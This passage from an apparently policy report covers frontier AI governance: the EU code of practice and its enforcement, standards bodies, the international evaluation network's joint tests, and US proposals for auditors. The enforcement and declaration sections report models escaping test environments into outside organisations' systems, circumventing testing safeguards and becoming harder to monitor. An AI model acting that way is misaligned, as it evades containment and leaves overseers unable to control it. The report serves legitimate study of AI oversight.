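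In the simple model of a voluntary scheme, a company that refused to join faced only the chance of a law. In the EU the law already exists, so a company compares the cost of following the code with the cost of proving compliance separately. If separate proof would cost €10 million, it will accept a code that costs €8 million but probably not one that costs €12 million. The code can therefore be fairly strict, provided that the AI Office demands just as much from companies that refuse to sign.

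### Who wrote the code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code to anyone with a relevant interest, and nearly 1,000 participants joined, including developers, smaller companies, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They led four working groups, published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and took comments on each. The final code was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, according to Jackson's *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook* (2025).

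Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the experts. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained in April 2025 that the workshops gave large technology companies privileged access.

The Commission was open about industry's role. When the code came out, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She was trying to persuade companies to sign, so she had a reason to stress how well it suited them.

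Separate meetings can improve a text, because a developer may be unwilling to explain in front of its competitors why a test would fail. But the other participants couldn't answer arguments they hadn't heard. The Commission could have reduced this problem by publishing each developer's requests, with trade secrets removed.

### What changed between the drafts

The clearest loss was in the list of risks. The first draft counted large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation. The third draft moved it to a second list of risks that developers only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the experts were narrowing a law legislators had already agreed.

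The final chapter partly reverses this. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also search systematically for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, though it may still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. The final text therefore covers less than the first draft but more than the third.

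Industry may have caused the change. Another possible explanation is that discrimination depends heavily on how an employer or a bank uses a model, and the Act covers those uses in its separate rules for high-risk systems. That division was reasonable in 2025, but legislators have since postponed the high-risk rules.

The change on outside evaluation was mostly a clarification. The first draft asked for sufficient independent testing before release but left unclear how much was sufficient. Under the final chapter, a developer needs qualified outside evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or it looked early for evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the model's risks. Both exceptions could become loopholes, and a developer has little reason to search hard for evaluators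 who might delay its launch. The developer also chooses the evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat did.

The text became stronger on incident reporting. The first draft had no fixed deadlines, but the final chapter sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The experts never filled the largest gap, which is that each signatory still decides how much risk is acceptable. It must justify its limit to the AI Office and may not release a model that exceeds it. These requirements are stricter than a promise to publish a framework, but a signatory can still choose a lenient limit.

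The code is not obviously weak compared with the Act. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) found that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of AI agents, while the code requires extensive measures against misuse and cyberattacks. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, made a similar point as a criticism, saying the code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta, one of the largest developers, rejected the code, which suggests that developers did not completely control the drafting.

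### Who signed

Meta refused to sign. Kaplan also said that the code created legal uncertainty and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it complies on transparency and copyright. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not among them.

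The list of companies signed up to the Commission's AI Code has become shorter. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 names on the first day. The large developers it mentioned are all still listed, and the Commission has not explained why others no longer are.

The signatories have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree how to apply the code consistently. This is useful because 21 companies could otherwise interpret the same sentence differently. But the taskforce could also loosen the code without changing its text, and outsiders would need to see its interpretations to tell whether it was doing so.

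### What enforcement has done since August

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes supervision in that year as "very cooperative". He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he saw the supervision from their side.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the office asked leading developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.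 Virkkunen would not name the recipients, but said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Cooperation can therefore still spare a developer formal questions. This is efficient if the developer has been open with the office, but risky if their contact has been friendly without being open.

That summer's incidents were harder cases. Besides the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests. Legal powers made a difference here, because a voluntary institute would have had to accept the documents or ask again.

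In October Virkkunen also urged companies to release new models only after they had passed safety tests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October. By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

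On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). In its first four months of enforcement, the Commission had asked many questions but had announced no fines, orders to change a model or formal proceedings against a frontier developer.

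These cases may fail because the Act exempts research. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the law covers a model that escapes from a test. Lawyers doubt it, because both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That reading of the duty to assess risks seems sensible, but a court might not accept it. If the Commission loses, the Act will have much the same gap as California's law, which also failed to cover the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in also came to light in July, before the Commission could fine anyone, so the Commission may have to show that some failure continued into August.

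It is also unclear how well incident reporting worked. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the OpenAI hack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act. Both could be true if the notice arrived after the blog post.

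More fundamentally, the AI Office also depends on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check these claims and to use all of its powers, including removing models from the market. The office has 36 people in its evaluation unit, so it will have to choose carefully which claims to check.

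### The standards committee

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the harmonised standards that the Act relies on for high-risk systems. The work went to their joint AI committee, JTC 21, whose members are mostly experts sent by national standards bodies.

| | Code of practice | Harmonised standards |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models | High-risk systems, so far |
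| Written by | 13 independent experts, after open consultation | Experts in JTC 21 |
| Legal benefit | A recognised way to show compliance | Presumption of conformity |
| Progress by late 2026 | In use since August 2025 | One standard published |
| Duties enforceable from | August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Companies pay for much of the work because they employ many of the experts. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory counted about 140 committee members, of whom just over half worked for companies or consultancies and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. It argued that the EU had let large technology companies write their own rules on matters such as bias, which involve political as well as technical choices. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more cautiously that industry's involvement could weaken the limits on AI agents.

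Defenders of the system reply that experts work by consensus and that national standards bodies, not companies, cast the formal votes. Consumer groups and trade unions have a recognised role, partly funded by the EU. The Commission can also refuse to give legal force to a standard that falls short of the Act. These safeguards are real, but a group that can afford only one expert cannot follow a dozen drafts at once the way a company with several can.

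The headcount does not show that the standards are weak. Judging that would require comparing the drafts with the Act's requirements, and most of the standards do not exist yet. A majority also matters less when members decide by consensus, because a few determined members can slow a text they cannot vote down. Industry influence may therefore show up in delays as much as in the wording.

CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the standards, in April and August 2025. That October they let some late drafts skip the usual final vote, which saved time but removed a chance for national bodies to object. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, CEN and CENELEC have published only the standard on quality management and are still developing the rest. The Commission has still not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

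There is no good evidence that companies stalled on purpose. The committee was trying to standardise a young technology, and its members disagreed about hard questions, such as how to measure bias. Many companies also wanted the standards quickly so that they would know how to comply.

### Postponing the rules for high-risk systems

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked the Commission to pause parts of the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed a delay as part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital laws. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026, aiming to help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval on 29 June, as EUbusiness' *Final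 green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

The omnibus delayed most high-risk rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices, the rules will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. But the omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which have applied since 2 December 2026. It left the duties on frontier models in place.

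The first argument for delay is that the standards were not ready. A company that had to comply in August 2026 would have had to guess what counted as an accurate or well-supervised system, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. A large company can afford that more easily than a start-up. Many governments were not ready either. Gao notes that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August.

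Supporters also worry that Europe will fall further behind the United States and China. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes the omnibus as the product of a growing political debate over balancing innovation and competitiveness with public protection. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to tell how much of Europe's lag comes from the AI Act, since most of the high-risk rules have never applied.

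Some critics of the Act think a delay does little for competitiveness. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems, and that the omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, companies will spend another 16 months unsure whether legislators will change the Act's excessive demands, then face the same demands in December 2027.

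Opponents of the delay stress the people affected in the meantime. Someone rejected for a job by faulty software can still use Europe's older laws on discrimination and data protection, but first has to suspect the software. The high-risk rules would make the company look for such faults before anyone complained. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to be ready on time. And it left a gap in the protection against discrimination, because the code had made assessing that risk optional for frontier models when the high-risk rules were still due in 2026.

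Making the law wait for standards could also give companies a reason to delay them. If compliance costs a company €3 million a year and the law cannot start until the standard is ready, each year of delay saves it €3 million. The Commission's original proposal would have created some of this incentive, because the rules would have started only once standards were available or a final date arrived. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. A company that delays a standard now only makes its own compliance harder, unless it expects legislators to postpone the rules again.

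## Can countries agree on common standards without settling on the weakest?

The EU could turn a negotiated text into law because its members share a legislature and a court. It shares no such institutions with the United States, Japan or Singapore, so any government can decline to follow a worldwide standard. If every country has to agree, the least willing one limits how strict the standard can be, just as the least willing company does in a voluntary scheme. The institutes have mostly avoided this problem by working on how to test models and leaving each government to decide which results are acceptable.

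### A network that dropped "safety" from its name

In November 2024, institutes and government offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's mission statement describes the members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

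In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. Its ten members stayed the same. In its press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the British government presented the change as a renewed focus on measurement.

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points on which the members agreed in San Diego. For instance, evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, and state how uncertain the results are. None of the points concerns how much risk is acceptable. The members also left open whether an evaluation should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm.

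The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, when they completed their first guidance document, which is voluntary. It advises outside evaluators on choosing tests, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping results comparable, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The members plan to work on AI agents next.

### Three institutes, one model, different scores

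The network's first joint test showed why it needed such guidance. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. They used public tests of ordinary skills because they wanted to compare their methods, not learn about the model. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

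| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, at first | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after corrections | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together to explain the gap in mathematics. They found that their software differed in how it picked out the final answer and how much text it let the model write. Singapore's score rose by more than six points after they fixed these differences.

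The reading comprehension scores differed because the American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. In response, the institutes documented their choices and reported a range of scores for different ways of prompting the model. They also discussed registering their methods before future tests.

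If the reading test had measured a dangerous ability, and no model scoring above 80 could be sold, this model would have failed in the United States and passed in Britain and Singapore. If all three countries had adopted the simpler British method, the American standard would have become weaker even though the limit stayed at 80. Adopting the American method would have strengthened the British and Singaporean standards.

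Agreeing on how to measure a model's abilities can change how strict a standard is. The San Diego consensus lets evaluators measure either a model's best performance or its performance in normal use, depending on their purpose. For dangerous abilities, measuring the best performance is safer, because a determined attacker will also work on the instructions they give the model.

### Deciding what counts as harm

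The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The institutes prepared more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards. Singapore ran them on two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another AI model judged the answers, and people from the institutes then checked its judgements.

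On average, the human checkers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English. The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, often because an answer opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a named man's hair. The AI judge accepted the reply because it was factual and included a warning, but the human checker thought it encouraged the user.

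Canada's team found a different problem in the Cantonese prompts. One was meant to test whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The team judged the answers under Canadian law, and the copyright expired in Canada in 2016, but in Britain it lasts until the end of 2035. The same answer could therefore be harmless in one country and unlawful in another, and better measurement would not settle which country was right.

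In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. This time the institutes added a second AI judge and left the judges' verdicts off the human checkers' main worksheet. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% and 23% for two models on tasks involving fraud and leaks of sensitive information.

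Those figures depend heavily on the definition of a pass. Some agents began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. People marked this as a failure, but some AI judges passed it because the agent had not finished the task. Checkers also disagreed about whether an agent could send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure too, so the pass rate measured both safety and usefulness.

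In a separate part of the exercise, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two models on 119 hacking challenges, ten times each. Most of the settings they varied made little difference, and the choice of challenges mattered most. But on 57% of the challenges in the easier set, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, so it matters how an institute counts successes. A model with a 20% chance of solving a challenge scores 20% on average but has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89), and an institute could honestly report either figure.

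### Who runs the tests

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them and designed the scoring. Neither Kenya nor Canada has a documented role in running a model in any exercise. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't be the whole explanation. The published records do not show whether either country wanted a larger role.

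The AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili, but they had little control over the scoring. A country in this position may have to accept a test that misses harms to its own people, even if its government would set a strict limit.

The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although the hacking tests used software from its institute. Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the network, but smaller groups have continued the work. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and Korean institutes tested how agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks. The Japanese and Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

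### How ISO and IEC agree a standard

The network can publish advice quickly because it needs only ten members to agree. ISO and IEC, the main international standards organisations, involve many more countries and follow a formal procedure. Each country has one member body and one vote. Their joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, had 39 participating and 26 observing members in August 2024, according to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024). By then it had published 31 standards and was working on 35 more.

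A standard normally goes through these steps:

1. A member proposes it. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must agree, and at least five must promise to send experts.
2. A working group writes a draft. National bodies nominate the experts, many of whom work for companies.
3. The subcommittee comments on drafts until it reaches consensus, which ISO and IEC define as the absence of sustained opposition on important points. Consensus doesn't require everyone to agree.
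4. The national bodies vote. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

If all 39 participating members and nobody else voted, ten could block a draft. The least willing country therefore can't stop a standard by itself, whereas it could stop an agreement that needed every signature. But drafters have good reason to satisfy objectors long before the vote, and compromises made then leave little public trace.

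ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. At that pace, the testing standard Singapore proposed in 2026 would appear in 2029. Members then normally review a standard every five years, or sooner if they choose. Fort also notes that most published standards cost money to read and that the national bodies rarely have deep expertise in AI. These bodies rely on advice from domestic organisations, which gives companies a chance to capture the process.

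A standard that countries agree on may set no level of safety. ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, requires the organisation to have criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, but lets the organisation choose those criteria. Countries with very different attitudes to risk can agree to such a requirement quite easily.

An international standard could also make it harder for a country to be stricter. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as protecting health. A government that set a stricter rule might have to defend it against claims that it is a trade barrier. How far these rules apply to AI models that companies provide online is unsettled.

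### Three routes for the institutes

Fort proposed three ways for the institutes to contribute, and thought they could work side by side.

The fastest option is for the institutes of the countries that signed the Seoul declaration to write standards themselves, including limits on how dangerous a frontier model may be. They have the expertise and are few enough to revise their work often, but other countries might not accept rules written by a group of mostly rich countries. The institutes' network has agreed on testing methods but has not set any limits.

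Another route would bring in China. Fort suggested starting with incident response plans, which could build trust without requiring the two sides to share values. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that the American and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. That makes this route more plausible than it was in 2024, but talks are still far from a common standard.

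The slowest and most widely accepted route goes through SC 42, where the institutes would advise their national bodies. NIST's drafts and Singapore's proposal both follow it. An institute's advice could make a committee less dependent on company experts if the institute doesn't get most of its information from the same companies.

Fort suggested combining the routes by having a small group write a standard and then submit it to SC 42. This would save time, but the wider membership could still remove the parts that made it strict.

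### Japan, South Korea and Singapore

All three countries have an institute in the network and want their industries to adopt AI quickly, but they have made very different choices about law.

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI law | AI promotion act, passed in May 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | None |
| Specific duties for the most capable models | None | Assess and reduce risks, and monitor incidents | None |
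| Fines under that law | None | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | Not applicable |
| Home of the institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Nanyang Technological University |

Japan's AI law mainly promotes research and use. Companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate misuse that harms people's rights and advise those involved, but they can't fine anyone under the law. The detailed guidance for business is voluntary, and the Japanese institute has published guides to evaluating AI systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. Companies therefore have little reason to resist the guidance, or to follow it when doing so is expensive.

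South Korea's law combines promoting AI with some binding duties. Its safety rules apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, the same threshold as in California. Companies must also tell people when they are dealing with generative AI, and they have further duties for systems in sensitive areas such as healthcare and hiring. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, until late January 2027 at the earliest, and the maximum fine will be very small for a frontier developer. But the law gives the Korean institute a statutory basis, which the American and British institutes lack.

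Singapore relies on free, easy-to-use tools. The network ran its language tests on Moonshot, one of Singapore's toolkits, so a small country without an AI law has had a large influence on how other governments test. But its government cannot make developers use the tools or act on bad results.

None of the three countries had to change its law to join the network's tests. South Korea introduced binding duties while it was testing alongside two countries that had none. This is fairly good evidence that governments can share methods without adopting the weakest member's rules. But agreeing on methods was easier in these tests because the institutes were mainly studying the methods themselves and no launch depended on the results. A government might argue harder over the scoring if a strict method would keep its own country's best model off the market.

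### Sharing a result without sharing a limit

Suppose the institutes agree on a test of whether a model can break into a company's network, and a new model succeeds in three attempts out of ten. One country forbids the release of any model that succeeds more than once in ten attempts. Another allows up to five successes, and a third has no limit. All three can accept the same result, even though the first blocks the model, the second allows it and the third publishes the score.

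If the three countries had to agree on one limit, the strictest would probably have to give way. If they share only the test, the strictest country can keep its limit, and the developer has to do the work only once. A shared test also shows people in the other two countries how much more risk their governments accept. But companies in the strictest country go without the model, which could lead it to relax its limit later.

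To avoid settling on the weakest standard, the shared method has to be a minimum, so that an institute can test harder when it suspects a problem. Institutes also need to exchange detailed results, because if they share only whether a model passed, whoever defines a pass sets the standard for everyone.

Governments came closer to discussing limits in the autumn of 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) followed several cases of AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards". In it, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, and consideration of an international body to set standards and check compliance. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that Singapore had signed but the United States, China, Britain, France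 and Japan had not.

Seven weeks later, nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed another text in Paris. Britain, France and Japan joined this time, while the United States, South Korea and Singapore are not listed as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) promises a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks. But developers agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate", and the safety standards are those that national authorities set or recognise.

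The Paris text is therefore weaker on testing than the earlier call, which no company had signed. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. The companies may have asked for the softer wording, but it could equally have been needed to get Britain or Japan to sign. The Paris text is stronger in other ways. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and the developers promised to have ways of shutting models down, even during training. Neither text is legally binding.

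Paris left the level of acceptable risk to national authorities, but few of them have chosen one. The EU lets developers propose their own limits, British ministers have not set any, and South Korea's law requires companies to reduce risks without specifying how far. Because almost no national limits exist, a common test could hardly lower them at the moment.

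## Could licensed auditors or an industry-funded standards body do better?

AISI depends on the developers and the US government for access to new models, and the American institute has published no evaluation of an American model since June 2026. Four designs from 2026 would give part of the institutes' work to private bodies. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an industry-funded standards body. The White House and six companies have agreed that developers should police themselves, with help from outside auditors. Several legislatures have turned to independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a government licenses to check developers against a safety standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have invited outside evaluators to work inside the companies.

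The table answers the same five questions for each design. Because the laws leave a lot open, the answers for licensed auditors follow the plan in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

| | Industry-funded body | White House accord | Licensed auditors | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
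| Who writes the standard? | The body, at first in consultation with developers | The companies | A separate standards body | Nobody; evaluator and company agree what to examine |
| Who checks? | The body, with federal agencies | Company staff, then an outside auditor | An auditor the company did not choose | Outsiders working inside the company |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry | Presumably each company | Developers, through a compulsory fund | Varies |
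| Who may publish? | Hassabis does not say | No known duty to publish | The public gets a short statement, the licensing body the full report | The evaluator, after the company's redactions |
| What follows from failure? | At first nothing, later no release in the US | The company should fix the problem | Retesting, and action by a regulator or court if the law allows it | The company decides |

### A standards body modelled on Wall Street's

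The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. On 14 July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed something similar for frontier AI. It would work roughly like this:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reaches the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
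2. At first, developers voluntarily share these models with the body up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and perhaps for deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with the tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

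Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI would sit on the board. Developers would help write the first tests, but Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger became serious enough.

Demis Hassabis hoped the body would be at work before the end of the year, he told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft were among those who praised the idea, according to Peers in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted something tougher. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he favours a federal agency like the aviation regulator, with the power from its first day to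 block a release.

Stigler would have asked why companies were so keen to have a regulator. They may be worried about the risks, and each may want its rivals to face the same tests. But the body would also control entry to the American market, including for foreign models and models that anyone can download. Users can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so it might fail a sensible test that an equally capable model passes because it stays on its developer's servers. That result could be right for safety and also remove a cheap competitor of the companies that paid for the test. Seats for open-source representatives would help if there were enough of them.

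Hassabis would also update the benchmarks as abilities advance and exempt every model below the thresholds. A dangerous model could then go untested just because newer models were more capable.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, think a body modeled on FINRA could work but that Hassabis left the difficult choices open. Their first concern is that companies funding their own evaluator create much the same conflict of interest as bond issuers paying for their own credit ratings. FINRA addresses this with a board on which public members outnumber industry members, but the public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

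The conflict could influence testing even if nobody asked for a favour. Suppose the body costs $300 million a year and the largest developer contributes a third. While membership is voluntary, that developer can leave, and the body would lose $100 million a year and probably many of its testers. Its managers would know this each time they tested one of that developer's models. A compulsory fee would remove most of the pressure, but Hassabis does not say whether contributions would be compulsory.

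Secrecy is a newer difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues point out that no FINRA inspection has produced a national security secret, whereas the standards body would hold unreleased models from every leading developer and would attract foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took charge of its work, it could effectively become an intelligence agency itself, but without their involvement it might miss model abilities that matter to them.

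They also doubt that allied governments would accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards, or that the public would trust one that ignored jobs and privacy. Moving the tests to a new body would not by itself improve them, because that body would inherit two problems the institutes already have: each company decides what access to grant, and the science of measurement is unsettled.

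Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-style plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In September the administration announced a much lighter approach.

### What the companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let the American institute test its models, was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each developer should set up:

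1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and keep it from getting into computer systems it should not.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes what they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

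This improves on the chemical industry's original code, under which companies assessed themselves. It also responds to the summer's incidents, in which models got into outside systems during tests. But the auditor judges whether the company's controls work, and the company can still choose how much risk they allow. Under the uplift test in the invented annex, a developer that permits an uplift of 25 percentage points and measures it carefully could pass the audit, while one that permits only 10 points but measures badly could fail.

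The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The institutes' role in those meetings, if any, is not public. This reverses the arrangement of 2023, when governments founded the institutes so that companies would not be alone in deciding what counts as good testing.

Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models, even though the accord relies on outside auditors. Mascellino notes that the text allows for the measures to become law eventually. That did not look close, since House Speaker Mike Johnson had just described consensus on AI legislation as "elusive".

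The signatories and the president's allies disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, credited the president with getting companies to accept responsibility for safety. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) said in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* that the accord was "in many ways a positive step" toward self-regulation but left questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

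Pascal is probably right that the accord gives a careless company little to fear. But a signatory could make part of it enforceable by copying it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, because a developer has to follow the framework it publishes. If none of the six signatories does this, that would be fairly good evidence that they want the promise to remain a moral commitment rather than a legal one.

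### Auditors with a licence

American legislators have taken up licensed auditors faster than any of the other designs. Kalkar and colleagues list the main laws and bills.

| Law or bill | Audits of developers | Who approves the auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Voluntary, in a pilot with up to five auditors | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Compulsory every year from 2028 for large frontier developers | Not specified, but auditors must be competent and financially independent |
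| California SB 813, enacted September 2026 | Voluntary | Government Operations Agency |
| Great American AI Act, federal draft of June 2026 | Every six months | CAISI |
| FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Compulsory every six months for very large frontier developers | Department of Commerce |

California's law regulates auditors but doesn't require companies to hire them. The state had dropped compulsory audits from SB 53 the year before. In Connecticut, a company that passes an audit can use the result as supporting evidence in a civil case, which gives it a reason to seek an audit but also to look for an easy one.

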